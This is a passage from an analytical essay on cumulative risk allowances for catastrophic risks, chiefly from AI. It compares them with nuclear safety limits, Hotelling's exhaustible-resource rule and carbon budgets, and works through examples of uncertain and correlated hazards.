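Campos and colleagues recommend that AI developers also state the risk they will tolerate per unit of time, preferably as probability multiplied by severity. One of their examples is a 10% annual limit on the chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. If the risk stays at that limit, the chance of at least one such event in ten years is 65%. A country might accept that for damage it can repair. If the event were an existential catastrophe, the same rule would grant a new 10% allowance each year, regardless of the risk already taken.

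Britain's nuclear limits are also yearly. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, report that a risk of death is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. The regulator's own guidance, ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2014), applies these figures to one individual's yearly risk of death from accidents at a whole site, which may contain several facilities, rather than to the chance that a plant kills somebody. For accidents that cause 100 or more deaths, ONR sets separate targets of one in 100,000 and one in ten million per year for each site.

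A person who lives near a site for 50 years at the upper limit for individuals runs a cumulative risk of about one in 200. At the lower figure, the risk is one in 20,000. Operators must reduce risks further wherever reasonably practicable, so they are not free to use the full amount that the upper limit allows.

ONR also restricts averaging over time. Suppose a worker's risk of death runs at one in 1,000 per year during a month of maintenance. The month adds only about one in 12,000, which would fit within the yearly limit of one in 10,000 if the rest of the year were safe enough. But ONR wants operators to avoid short-term risks that would exceed the limit if they continued, except in special circumstances, and does not accept short duration alone as a justification. An operator therefore cannot save unused risk from eleven quiet months for the twelfth.

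One of the special circumstances is a short period of higher risk that leads to a safer state, such as cleaning out an old facility. A strict limit on risk at every moment would forbid the work and leave the old danger in place, as the cap in the earlier example kept a civilisation at level 50. ONR handles such cases by judgement. An authority with a cumulative allowance could compare the total risk of cleaning up with the total risk of waiting.

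Most AI companies do not set even a yearly probability. According to Ziosi and colleagues, they mainly use capability thresholds, levels of performance that trigger safety measures. Campos and colleagues explain how to connect such a threshold to a risk limit. Developers choose a tolerable risk, estimate the danger from a model at a given capability, and work out how effective the safeguards must be. If a model would carry a 20% yearly risk without safeguards and the limit is 1%, the safeguards must remove 95% of the risk.

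That calculation still covers only one model in one year. If ten companies each run an independent 1% risk of catastrophe per year, the cumulative risk is 9.6% after one year and 63% after ten, even though every company has stayed within its limit. A threshold based on capability alone does not account for how many models are in use or how long they are used.

Some developers instead assess marginal risk, which Ziosi and colleagues define as the difference in risk relative to a chosen baseline. This is reasonable when a company wants to know what one release would change. If other models already provide a dangerous capability, another may add little risk. But companies choose different baselines, including their own previous model and their competitors' models, and these baselines change over time. Ziosi and colleagues warn of a "boiling frog" effect, in which total risk rises without anyone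 detecting it.

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 1% per year before a company's first release, and each yearly release may raise it by at most half a percentage point over the previous model. Ten releases can all pass this test while the yearly risk rises to 6%, and the cumulative risk over the ten years is 32%. If every release were instead compared with the original 1%, the second of these releases would fail. The yearly risk could never exceed 1.5%, and the cumulative risk would be at most 14%.

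## How uncertain and linked risks change the count

Nobody knows the true risk of catastrophe from a new technology, and an estimate that is too high for one period is probably too high for the next as well. Log survival and integrated hazard give the same total when people know the hazard rate, but when people average over its possible values, one total can be almost twice the other.

Suppose humanity has to get through ten periods, with a 50% chance that all of them are safe and a 50% chance that each carries a 20% risk of catastrophe. Of 100 such worlds, 50 are safe and all of those survive. The other 50 face a 20% risk ten times over, and 5.4 of them survive on average (0.8¹⁰ is 10.7%). The overall chance of survival is 55.4%, whereas applying the average risk of 10% to every period would give 34.9% (0.9¹⁰).

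| Method | Chance of survival |
|---|---|
| Follow the safe and the dangerous worlds separately | 55.4% |
| Multiply, using the average risk of 10% per period | 34.9% |
| Integrate the average hazard rate | 32.8% |
| Add the average risks, which come to 100% | 0% |

The integrated hazard is 0.2231 per period in a dangerous world and zero in a safe one. The average is 0.1116 per period, or 1.116 over all ten periods. But the log-survival stock actually falls by only 0.591, which is −ln 0.554, where 0.554 is the overall probability of surviving all ten periods.

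Jensen's inequality explains the gap. The first units of hazard end more worlds than later units do, because fewer worlds are left by then. Survival therefore falls steeply at first and then levels off as hazard increases, and for any curve of that shape, the average of its values is higher than its value at the average. If 100 worlds all have an integrated hazard of 1.116, 32.8% survive. Moving all the hazard from one half of the worlds to the other raises survival by 67 points, to 100%, in the half that is now safe, but lowers it by only 22 points, to 10.7%, in the half with double the hazard. Overall survival rises to 55.4%, although the average hazard is unchanged.

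The 34.9% would be correct if a separate coin toss decided whether each period was safe, but here one toss decides all ten. Averaging the risks gives the right result for the first period, and the error grows from the second period on.

An authority could easily make this mistake. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes that outside assessors estimate the existential risk from each AI company over a coming period, and that a weighted average of their estimates determine whether the company is within its limit. If one assessor says 0% and an equally trusted one says 20%, the average is 10%. But if the authority kept weighting these estimates equally for ten periods, it would count 1.054 log units for a risk that amounts to 0.591.

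### Survival as evidence

The product formula becomes exact again if the authority recalculates each period's risk given survival so far. After one period, all 50 safe worlds and 40 of the 50 dangerous ones remain, so a surviving world has a 40 in 90 chance of being dangerous. Its risk in the second period is 20% of that, or 8.9%.

| Period | Chance that the world is dangerous | Period risk | Log draw | Survival by the end |
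|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 10.0% | 0.105 | 90.0% |
| 2 | 44.4% | 8.9% | 0.093 | 82.0% |
| 3 | 39.0% | 7.8% | 0.081 | 75.6% |
| 5 | 29.1% | 5.8% | 0.060 | 66.4% |
| 10 | 11.8% | 2.4% | 0.024 | 55.4% |

The ten log draws add up to 0.591. The ten updated period risks add up to 57%, which is still more than the cumulative risk of 44.6% but far less than 100%.

Surviving a period is evidence that the world is safe, so later periods draw less from the allowance. Survival does not restore what earlier periods drew. A civilisation with a 50% allowance starts with 0.693 log units and has 0.102 left after ten safe periods. It can still continue for ever, because the draws shrink so fast that their total never passes 0.693. In Russian roulette, a player who already knows that the risk is one in six learns nothing about it from surviving, so each pull draws as much as the last.

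Survival does not make a dangerous world safer. About one in ten of the worlds that survive ten periods is dangerous, and those worlds still face a 20% risk in the eleventh.

Singpurwalla (2006), in *Reliability and Risk*, distinguishes the "model" failure rate, which an assessor would use if she knew the unknown quantity, from the "predictive" failure rate, which she gets by averaging over her uncertainty about it. Software does not wear out, so its model rate may be constant, but its predictive rate falls as it keeps working and people grow more confident in it. Integrating the predictive rate gives exactly the log-survival total, so an authority can use integrated hazard for an unknown danger if it keeps updating the rate. *When Is the Gini Loading More Prudent?* (2026) proves more generally that a mixture of possibilities has a falling hazard rate if each possibility's rate is falling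 or constant.

Over long spans, the effect is very large. *Extinction risk and longtermism* points out that the Stern Review's 0.1% per year would justify compounding at a constant rate only if people were sure that the rate was fixed. Suppose instead that 0.1% is the average of many possible rates, with lower rates more likely than higher ones. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* explains a formula that fits this case. Sozou, a researcher on discounting, derived it for people and animals who store something and do not know how likely they are to lose it. If the possible rates have an exponential distribution with an average of k, then

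S(t) = 1/(1 + kt)

| Years | Survival if the rate is known to be 0.1% | Survival if 0.1% is only the average |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90.5% | 90.9% |
| 5,000 | 0.7% | 16.7% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 9.1% |

The two columns hardly differ over a century. Over 10,000 years, nearly all the probability of survival comes from worlds where the rate was low from the start.

AI agents show a falling hazard of a much less serious kind, that of failing during a task. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord withdrew his earlier suggestion that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task. With a constant hazard, an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of all two-hour tasks. Ord now expects agents to do better than a constant hazard implies on longer tasks and worse on shorter ones. A mixture of easy and hard tasks could produce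 this pattern even if the hazard within each task never changed.

### When survival is weak evidence

Survival is evidence of safety only to the extent that it would have been less likely in a dangerous world. Suppose the dangerous possibility is that the first five AI systems are harmless and each later one carries a 20% risk. Humanity would survive the first five systems either way, so the chance that this possibility is true remains 50%. The sixth system therefore carries a 10% risk, not the 4.9% it would carry if surviving each of the first five had been evidence of safety. If each new system might instead have a flaw unrelated to those of earlier systems, the risk stays at 10% every time, and the 34.9% figure is correct.

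Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, returns to the 18-month scenario with a 75% probability of catastrophe and puts three-quarters of its integrated hazard in the last three months, when the AI is most capable. If there is an even chance that this scenario is right and an even chance that there is no danger at all, the risk over the whole 18 months is 37.5%. After 15 safe months, the risk over the remaining three is still about 27%. If the same total hazard were spread evenly over the 18 months, the risk over those last three months would be about 5%.

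A safe year with today's model is fairly good evidence about that model but much weaker evidence about its successor, because, as Gan notes, nobody yet knows the successor's properties. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, distinguish learning by waiting from learning by scaling a technology up. Waiting takes time, while scaling up may commit society to a dangerous technology before anyone knows it is dangerous. Some of the evidence that would justify a smaller draw on the allowance is therefore available only after people have taken the risk.

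A long record can mislead in the same way. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* criticises astrophysicist J. Richard Gott's rule, which amounts to setting the hazard rate at one divided by the present age. *Homo sapiens* is about 2,000 centuries old, so the rule gives a risk of 0.05% for the next century, less than a three-hundredth of Ord's one in six. But more than half of Ord's estimate comes from AI, which posed no danger for almost all of those centuries. The paper's counterexample to Gott's long-term predictions is the human lifespan, in which a long period with a low death rate comes before a fairly rapid end.

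Even so, a rising danger does not cancel the evidence from survival altogether. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, shows that things with longer pasts can have longer expected futures even when their hazard rate is constant or rising, provided that people are unsure how high it is. Singpurwalla describes a case in which the predictive rate falls and then rises. For example, suppose the hazard rate has an unknown constant part, which averages 0.1 per year and has an exponential distribution, and a known part that grows by 0.001 each year. After t years of survival, the predictive rate is

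1/(10 + t) + 0.001t

The rate starts at 0.1, falls to about 0.053 after 22 years, and is back at 0.1 after 90. A generation that saw it fall for two decades and assumed it would keep falling would badly underestimate its later draws.

### Several dangers at once

Different dangers can share an unknown, just as different periods can. Suppose one danger has an integrated hazard of 0.1054, which is a 10% risk on its own, and another has 0.2231, which is a 20% risk. They have positive dependence if a world that withstands one of them is more likely than average to withstand the other. In that case, Singpurwalla gives these bounds:

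e^−(X₁ + X₂) ≤ S ≤ e^−(the larger of X₁ and X₂)

If the dangers are independent, adding their hazards gives a 72% chance of survival (90% of 80%), which is the lower bound. The larger hazard alone gives the upper bound, 80%. The cumulative risk is therefore between 20% and 28%.

The range follows from his idea of a hidden endowment, the hazard potential. Of 100 worlds, 10 have too little of it to withstand the smaller danger and 20 have too little to withstand the larger. If each world has a single endowment for both dangers, the 10 are among the 20, so 80 worlds survive. If each world has a separate, unrelated endowment for each danger, only two worlds are too weak for both, so 28 fail and 72 survive.

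Singpurwalla argues that a single item has only one endowment, so the largest hazard alone should decide whether it survives. This is hard to accept when the item is humanity, because a 10% risk of an asteroid impact would then add nothing to a 20% risk from an engineered pathogen. The upper bound is more plausible for dangers that exploit the same weakness, such as two AI systems that could escape through the same hole in a company's security.

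The lower bound can also fail if the dependence is negative, as it was for the two laboratories that opened different vials from the same set. In one of Singpurwalla's examples, which uses a distribution devised by the statistician Emil Gumbel, the total hazard is X₁ + X₂ + θX₁X₂, where θ is between 0 and 1. With θ at 1, survival is 70.3%, below the supposed minimum of 72%. The union bound still holds, so the cumulative risk cannot exceed 30%, the sum of the two period risks.

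### Separate ledgers for one flaw

Singpurwalla traces dependence between lifetimes to factors such as common design and manufacture, and AI companies may well have both. Suppose ten companies build products on the same model, which has a 10% chance of containing a hidden flaw. If the flaw exists, each company's use of the model has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. Each company therefore correctly records a 2% risk in its own ledger.

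| How the authority combines the ten entries | Cumulative risk |
|---|---|
| Adds them | 20% |
| Multiplies the survival chances | 18.3% |
| Treats the flaw as shared | 8.9% |

Like the repeated checks on the robot's steering, the ledgers overcount because every entry includes the same possible flaw. In 90 of 100 worlds the model is sound, and adding companies does not make it dangerous. Together the ledgers record 0.202 log units, but the true draw is 0.094.

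A better system would have one ledger for the shared model and a separate one for each company's own faults. If ten companies had already used the model safely, an eleventh would add only about 0.2 percentage points to the cumulative risk. This creates a fairness problem, because the first company uses more of the allowance than later ones do for the same conduct. The authority could divide the total use equally among the companies without changing it.

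Cumulative risk depends on how closely the companies' risks are linked. The AI Futures Project suggests a limit of roughly 1% existential risk per company per month, based on three companies and a target of about 40% in total. Over 18 months at 1% a month, three companies with independent risks have a cumulative risk of 42%. If any failure would strike all three at once, the cumulative risk is 16.5%, and each company could run 2.8% a month for a total of about 40%. At 1% a month, the true figure probably lies between 16.5% and 42%, since companies share research methods but also make their own mistakes.

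### Revising an old estimate

People may learn years later that an old risk estimate was wrong. Koh and Sanguanmoo note that new information can change how people should interpret signals from an earlier stage of a technology, and that some side effects become visible only with time. The authority then has to decide whether to use the new estimate to recalculate the risk already counted against the allowance or keep the original figure.

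Suppose humanity accepts a cumulative risk of 10%. Assessors think the risk in the first decade is equally likely to be 2% or 6%, so the authority records the average, 4%. Humanity survives the decade, and a laboratory study then establishes which figure was right.

| Risk found by the study | Later risk allowed if the entry stays closed | Cumulative risk | Later risk allowed if the authority re-enters the draw | Cumulative risk |
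|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6.25% | 8.1% | 8.2% | 10% |
| 6% | 6.25% | 11.9% | 4.3% | 10% |

The case for revising the entry is that people set the limit to restrict the real danger. If the study finds 6% and the entry stays at 4%, the authority will knowingly let the total reach 11.9%. Everyone should agree to use the new figure for future draws, so the dispute is only about the past one, but it still affects how much time is left. If the danger continues at 6% per decade, keeping the old entry leaves room for about ten more years, and revising it leaves room for about seven.

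Those who would leave the entry closed can reply that the authority has kept its promise. Before the study, good and bad news were equally likely, and the two possible estimates, 8.1% and 11.9%, average to 10%. The same argument works for any series of estimates, provided that each was the best available when the authority entered it. Closed entries also let a generation plan without fear that a new study will wipe out its allowance. Koh and Sanguanmoo treat past charges as settled when they test whether a regulator would still want to follow its own policy later on, although their charges are payments by a company, not draws on a risk allowance. Singpurwalla's view of probability also supports closed entries. He holds that a failure rate is an assessor's judgment and does not exist outside her mind, so a judgment that was sound when she made it needs no correction.

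The choice depends on whether the limit applies on average or in every case. Gan applies the stricter standard to a regulator who does not know how productive safety research is, requiring a guarantee to hold at every level of productivity the regulator cannot rule out. An authority that wants the same protection here should re-enter past draws, since the total is then 10% whatever the study finds. But re-entry cannot always keep the total within the limit. If the study found that the first decade's risk had been 15%, no later caution could bring the total back to 10%. Gan similarly notes that a later pause cannot undo an earlier breach of a monthly ceiling.

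Whichever rule the authority chooses, it has to apply the rule to good and bad news alike. If companies could reopen an entry only when the news was good, the cumulative risk judged from the start would be 10.9%. But if the assessors entered 4% because they overlooked evidence that pointed to 6%, the authority should correct the mistake, because there was never an equal chance of good news.

Humanity's survival alone is not a reason to revise past draws on the allowance. After ten safe periods in the two-world example, survivors put the risk per period at 1.9%. If they re-entered all ten draws at that figure, the total would fall from 0.591 to 0.196 log units, restoring two-thirds of the allowance they had used. The updated period risks already account for their survival, so re-entering the draws would count that evidence twice.

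## How far the comparison with an oil reserve holds

An oil company never has to decide whether to re-enter a past draw in its accounts, because a meter counts the barrels as they leave the ground. Oil is also simpler than risk in several other ways. Some of these differences disappear when an authority counts its allowance in log units, but others remain in any unit.

### Hotelling's problem and its risk version

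In 1931 the economist Harold Hotelling asked how fast a mine's owner should extract its contents. The mine holds a fixed amount, each unit extracted leaves one fewer, and the owner chooses when to extract. Tannira and Bettencourt (2026) restate the problem in modern notation in *Why wait?*. A unit in the ground "neither grows nor perishes", so an owner gains by waiting only if the price rises. At an interest rate of 5%, an owner who can make a $50 profit on a barrel today should keep it if the profit will be more than $52.50 next year, and sell now if it will be less. When every owner reasons this way, their sales push the market towards prices at which the profit on a barrel rises by 5% a year. Economists call this Hotelling's rule.

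Khabarov, Smirnov and Obersteiner (2023), in *A note on the logical inconsistency of the Hotelling Rule*, object that a company facing such prices has no reason to prefer one extraction date to another. They conclude that the rule is an assumption about prices, not a solution to the owner's problem. Their criticism does not affect the assumption of a fixed stock, which matters most for risk.

Hotelling's own theory described something more abstract than an oil field. Missemer, Gaspard and Ferreira da Cunha (2022), in *From Depreciation to Exhaustible Resources*, show from his papers that he came to the subject through accounting, while working out how machines lose value. He wrote about "exhaustible assets", and his basic rule covers any asset whose only feature is a finite, known amount. Applying it to real minerals and oil required further principles, for instance to deal with rising costs.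 A risk allowance may therefore be more like Hotelling's asset than like oil.

Let M be the amount left in the mine and q the rate of extraction. Let B be the log units left in a risk allowance, P the percentage points left, h the hazard rate and S the survival probability. Then

dM/dt = −q

dB/dt = −h

dP/dt = −h × S

The first two equations have the same form. In a draft from November 1924, Hotelling required total extraction over time to equal the amount in the mine. In log units, the corresponding rule limits total hazard over time to at most −ln(1 − D), where D is the accepted cumulative risk.

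The same hazard uses fewer percentage points of the allowance later on, as with the trigger pulls. At a constant hazard rate of 5% a year, the first year uses 4.9 points. After 12 years, survival is down to 55%, and the next year uses 2.7 points. The log balance falls by 0.05 in both years, so the comparison with oil works much better in log units than in percentage points.

### Saving a draw for later

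*Optimal Exploration of an Exhaustible Resource with Stochastic Discoveries* (2022) builds on Hotelling's problem and assumes that reserves do not decay and cost nothing to store. Oil left in the ground this year will still be there next year, whatever anyone decides. But when a government avoids a 1% risk this year, all that remains is an entry in the accounts that lets someone run a 1% risk later.

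The permission has value only if later authorities honour it. They might cancel it because they think the founders were too lax, or let it lapse, as Britain's nuclear regulator does when it refuses to let operators save unused risk from quiet months. Suppose a laboratory has permission for one dangerous experiment, and there is a 20% chance each decade that the authority will cancel unused permissions. Even with no interest to consider, waiting a decade is worthwhile only if the experiment becomes at least 25% more valuable.

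Tannira and Bettencourt treat the chance of losing a reward as part of the discount rate, so a permission that may be cancelled is like food that may spoil. A laboratory that distrusts the authority has a reason to take its risks early, before anyone has learned how to reduce them. An authority that wants laboratories to wait therefore has to protect unused permissions from cancellation.

The source of the danger also matters. A laboratory can postpone an experiment and run it later with the same benefit. But if the danger comes from living with a technology, going without it for a year loses that year's benefits, and nobody can recover them by using the technology twice in the following year. The saved allowance can still go to a different risk, or to an extra year of use at the end.

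### The cost of avoiding a draw

An oil owner pays to extract each barrel, and Hotelling subtracts this cost from the price. Running a risk usually costs nothing at the time, but avoiding it has a cost. In the model of Trammell and Aschenbrenner, a planner lowers the hazard rate by giving up consumption, and the first sacrifices lower it the most. If the hazard rate is proportional to the square of the share of consumption that people keep, giving up the first tenth removes 19% of the hazard. Cutting consumption from a fifth of its original level to a tenth removes only 3% of the original hazard.

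This difference does less damage to the comparison than it might seem to, because the money saved by not avoiding a draw can play the part of the oil price. A government might be able to avoid a draw of 0.01 today for $1 billion. At 5% interest, that money would grow to $1.63 billion in ten years. If avoiding the same draw then will cost $3 billion, the government should pay now and keep the allowance for later. If it will cost $1.2 billion, the government should use the allowance now and pay later. (This ignores the fact that an earlier catastrophe destroys more of the future.)

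The more serious difference is that a risk allowance can run down even when nobody does anything, whereas an oil field stays full if its owner is idle. If existing dangers carry a hazard rate of 0.1% a year, they would use up a 10% allowance in about 105 years even if nobody took any new risks. The authority therefore has to spend money to reduce these dangers before it can decide how to use the rest of the allowance.

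### A draw can leave nobody to use the rest

Any draw on a risk allowance may kill everyone who would have used the remainder, whereas selling a barrel of oil does not endanger the owner's other barrels. The timing of a draw therefore matters even when its size stays the same.

With a constant price and no interest, an oil owner would not care when to sell, but timing matters for a risk allowance. Suppose the civilisation described earlier has five decades left, and its allowance covers only one decade of a programme that adds 0.3 units to a decade at a 10% risk. Using the allowance in the last decade gives an expected value of 5.17 units, while using it in the first gives 4.77, even though the draw is 0.1054 in both cases. The programme would have to add about 0.74 units to be equally good in the first decade.

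Running the programme early can be better than waiting. If one decade of the programme produced a technology that added 0.3 units to that decade and every later one, running it at the start would give the highest expected value, 5.85.

Two costs of a draw are at work here. Let V be the value of the future that the survivors stand to lose, and let λ be the value of one more unit of allowance. On the best plan, people take on more risk up to the point where

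benefit per unit of hazard = V + λ

For oil, the profit on a barrel must cover only λ, the value of having one more barrel in the ground. Survival also changes Hotelling's rule. On the best plan, λ rises at the discount rate plus the hazard rate, because a unit saved for later is useful only if people survive to spend it. With a discount rate of 2% and a hazard rate of 1%, λ rises by 3% a year. This agrees with Tannira and Bettencourt, who consider the chance of not being there to collect a reward the most important source of discounting.

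It also means that civilisations, on average, use less than they plan to. Of 100 that intend to use all of a 50% allowance, or 0.693 log units, 50 suffer a catastrophe before using all of it. The average amount used is 0.5 log units, and in general this average equals the cumulative risk. The two units differ because log units count all the planned draws, whereas percentage points count only those that civilisations live to make, on average.

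### Estimates in place of a meter

The owner of an oil reserve can measure what comes out but has to estimate what is left, which is why economists study cake-eating problems in which the size of the cake is unknown. An authority that sets a risk allowance knows exactly how large the allowance is but has to estimate every draw.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think nobody can do this well enough for AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a forecaster has only three ways to convince a sceptic. The first is to use past cases, as car insurers do, but nothing like human extinction caused by AI has happened before. The second is to use a reliable theory. That works for asteroids, because astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to the frequency of large ones, but there is no such theory of how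 AI will develop or how people will govern it. The third is to use personal judgement, but forecasters' judgements differ enormously.

Their main evidence is a tournament in late 2022, in which AI experts and people with strong forecasting records spent months trying to persuade one another. The table converts some of the forecasts of extinction from AI by 2100 into draws on a 10% allowance.

| Forecast | Probability | Log draw | Share of a 10% allowance |
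|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts, upper quartile | 12% | 0.128 | 121% |
| AI experts, median | 3% | 0.030 | 29% |
| AI experts, lower quartile | 0.25% | 0.0025 | 2.4% |
| Skilled forecasters, upper quartile | 1% | 0.010 | 9.5% |
| Skilled forecasters, median | 0.38% | 0.0038 | 3.6% |

Depending on which forecasters the authority believes, AI uses up the whole allowance before 2100 or uses very little of it. The choice of unit matters far less than the choice of forecaster. Taking a logarithm changes a draw of 0.12 to 0.128, while moving from the upper to the lower quartile of the AI experts' forecasts divides the draw by almost fifty. The forecasts are four years old, and the forecasters would probably give different numbers today, but their disagreement would be just as hard to settle.

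A good track record would not settle it either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of ten thousand. Yet showing reliably that the first forecaster was better would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts with one common scoring method and about a trillion with another.

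SquirrelInHell replied to such doubts that upper bounds are enough, but a bound covers only the dangers somebody has thought of. A critic in the discussion of risk contracts gave the example of Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that collapsed even though its models had given a low upper bound on its risk. Suppose engineers calculate at most a 0.01% chance that a system causes a catastrophe, but there is a 1% chance that their model is wrong, in which case the risk is 10%. The overall risk is then about 0.11%, eleven times their bound. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that no model can estimate the probability that it is itself wrong.

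An authority that counts upper bounds against the allowance also puts the burden of proof on people who want to build AI. If it treated 12% as the bound, a 10% allowance would forbid the technology, although the median skilled forecaster put the risk at 0.38%. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden on people who want to restrict AI, since a government should be able to justify limits on freedom to those who lose by them. One reader of *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary.

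The reader is right about that, but the authority still has no way to measure how much risk each draw uses. Where engineers understand how a system fails, they can put bounds on each draw, which makes the accounts informative about the risk taken. For loss of control over AI, the accounts would at present mostly reflect whichever forecast the authority had chosen to believe.

### Going past zero

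Oil extraction has to stop when the field runs dry, but dangerous experiments can continue after a risk allowance reaches zero. The next experiment is just as easy to run as the last one and may be just as profitable, so people stop only if they obey the rule or somebody makes them.

Climate policy shows how weak a chosen limit can be. Governments agreed in Paris in 2015 to try to hold global warming to 1.5°C. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that the UN Environment Programme now calls a temporary breach "inevitable" after "decades of insufficient climate action". Temperature measurements showed that limit approaching, whereas a civilisation that exceeded its risk allowance and survived would see no sign that it had done so.

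An authority could allow for disobedience when it sets the limit, as SquirrelInHell's rules do, but the limit quickly becomes very restrictive. Suppose there is a 20% chance that later generations will ignore the limit and run a cumulative risk of 50%. A 10% limit then gives an overall risk of 18%. To bring that down to 10%, the authority would have to allow obedient generations no risk at all. It would do better to work on making disobedience less likely.

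### A limit that someone has to choose

Geology fixed the size of an oil field, so nobody has to defend it. A 10% risk allowance exists only because someone picked 10%, and anyone can ask why it isn't 1% or 20%.

When the commenter asked where the figure of 10⁻¹⁵ per person in SquirrelInHell's proposal had come from, SquirrelInHell answered that people would choose the total arbitrarily. That was candid, but few people would give up something valuable for the sake of an arbitrary number.

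A government could decide that people should not add more risk than nature already imposes. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that natural catastrophes have less than a one in 870,000 chance of ending humanity in any year, or about one in 8,700 per century. Ord's estimate for this century is more than a thousand times that limit. Choosing this limit is still a decision, though it may seem less arbitrary, because the natural rate only measures how much danger people have lived with, not how much more they should accept in return for cheap energy or cures for diseases.

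Consent is another possible basis for some risks, as when a climber chooses to accept a 1% chance of death. But most of the people a cumulative allowance would affect have not been born, so they cannot consent. The founders would be deciding for them both how much danger to inherit and how much room to leave for risks of their own. Narayanan and Kapoor's principle that a state must be able to justify itself to the people it restricts applies here too, because people whom others put in danger are also owed a justification.

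Somebody must also choose what period the allowance covers, what counts as a catastrophe and who receives which share. Equal shares for everyone alive would favour the present generation over later ones, and an auction would favour the rich. The question of shares also arises for oil, because the law determines who owns a field, though not how much oil it contains.

People can also raise a limit they have chosen. In *Optimal Exploration of an Exhaustible Resource with Stochastic Discoveries*, owners can add to their reserves by exploring, which is worth doing only once the price has reached a critical level. People would likewise have the strongest motive to enlarge a risk allowance when little of it was left and permissions had become valuable. A vote to raise the limit from 10% to 20% would immediately add 0.118 log units to the allowance. Unlike an oil discovery, which gives people more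 of something useful, a larger allowance only permits them to take more risk.

The allowance is therefore a rule rather than a thing, but rules can still have exact consequences. Once an authority has settled on 10%, arithmetic determines how much is left after a given draw, and a later generation that calculates it differently has made a mistake. Whether an authority needs such a rule is still an open question.

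### Whether a planner needs an allowance

The commenter suspected that anyone choosing an allowance sensibly would weigh the downsides against the benefits. But a planner who can do that for the total can also do it for each decision, which makes the total unnecessary.

To illustrate the objection, suppose a civilisation values its future at 100 units. It can run up to five experiments, each with an independent 1% risk of catastrophe. If the civilisation survives, the experiments would add 5, 3, 2, 0.8 and 0.5 units to its future. The planner runs the most valuable experiments first.

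| Experiments run | Cumulative risk | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100.0 |
| 1 | 1.0% | 104.0 |
| 2 | 2.0% | 105.9 |
| 3 | 3.0% | 106.7 |
| 4 | 3.9% | 106.4 |
| 5 | 4.9% | 105.8 |

The planner runs three experiments and stops, because the fourth would put more than one unit at risk to gain 0.8. An allowance of 3% would change nothing, and neither would one of 5%, since the planner would leave part of it unused. An allowance of 1% would rule out two worthwhile experiments and leave the civilisation almost three units worse off.

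An extra barrel is normally worth something to the owner of an oil field, who cannot create one, but this planner can raise the risk limit whenever a higher limit is worth something. An extra percentage point of allowance is worth 1.9 units to the planner when the limit is 1%, 0.9 when it is 2%, and nothing when it is 3%. A planner without an allowance drops λ from the earlier equation and compares the benefit of a risk with V alone, as the planner in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model does.

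But the world does not have one planner, as SquirrelInHell pointed out. Suppose 205 companies each control one experiment with a 1% risk. Five of them control the experiments above, and the other 200 control experiments that would add 0.1 units each. Every company keeps the gain from its own experiment, and its share of the common future is worth about half a unit. A 1% risk to that share lowers its expected value by about 0.005 units, less than the gain from any of the experiments, so every company goes ahead. The cumulative risk is 87%, and the expected value falls from 100 units to 17.

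A 3% allowance would prevent this. If the authority sold three permits, each allowing one percentage point of risk, the three companies with the most to gain could outbid the others, and the result would match the planner's. So the objection is correct about a single planner but fails when many people can each endanger everyone.

An authority could also solve the problem without setting a total, by charging companies for the risk they create. A fee of about 1.07 units for each 1% risk, roughly the harm to everyone, would again leave only the three best experiments. But a fee depends more on good information than an allowance does. If the 200 other companies turned out to be willing to pay 1.1 units instead of 0.1, they would all go ahead and the cumulative risk would again be 87%. Under the allowance, there would still be three experiments. The authority could raise the fee, but only if it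 noticed the demand before the experiments took place. When the harm can't be undone, this is a strong reason to fix the total.

An allowance may also help people who disagree about what the future is worth. The planner ran three experiments because the future was worth 100 units. At 1,000 units it would do best to run none, and at 30 it would do best to run all five. Narayanan and Kapoor note that some people assign extinction an almost unlimited negative value, so that preventing it outweighs everything else, however small the risk. They compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal happiness makes belief in God rational. People who will never agree on such a value might still agree to a ceiling of 3%, as political opponents can agree on a speed limit without agreeing on the value of a life.

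None of this makes companies keep to an allowance. The commenter asked why anyone who did not already put humanity's survival first would do so, and SquirrelInHell could only hope that the people who build AI do put survival first. Carbon dioxide permits work because governments measure emissions and punish companies that exceed their limits, and a market in risk would need the same measurement and enforcement.

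### The carbon budget

A risk allowance is more like a carbon budget than an oil reserve. A carbon budget is the total amount of carbon dioxide that people can still emit while keeping a given chance of staying below a given temperature. People choose the temperature and the chance, and physics then determines the number of tonnes.

The physical part depends on a near-linear relationship between total emissions and warming, described in the IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* (2021). The central estimate is 0.45°C for every trillion tonnes. Human-caused warming averaged 1.24°C from 2016 to 2025, and other pollutants will probably add 0.10°C. That leaves 0.16°C below the 1.5°C limit, or about 360 billion tonnes counted from the middle of the decade. About 220 billion of those had been emitted by the end of 2025. The table shows what was left at the start of 2026, in billions of tonnes, allowing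 only for uncertainty about how strongly the climate responds.

| Chance of staying within the limit | 1.5°C | 2°C |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 130 | 1,050 |
| 67% | 80 | 860 |
| 83% | 30 | 690 |

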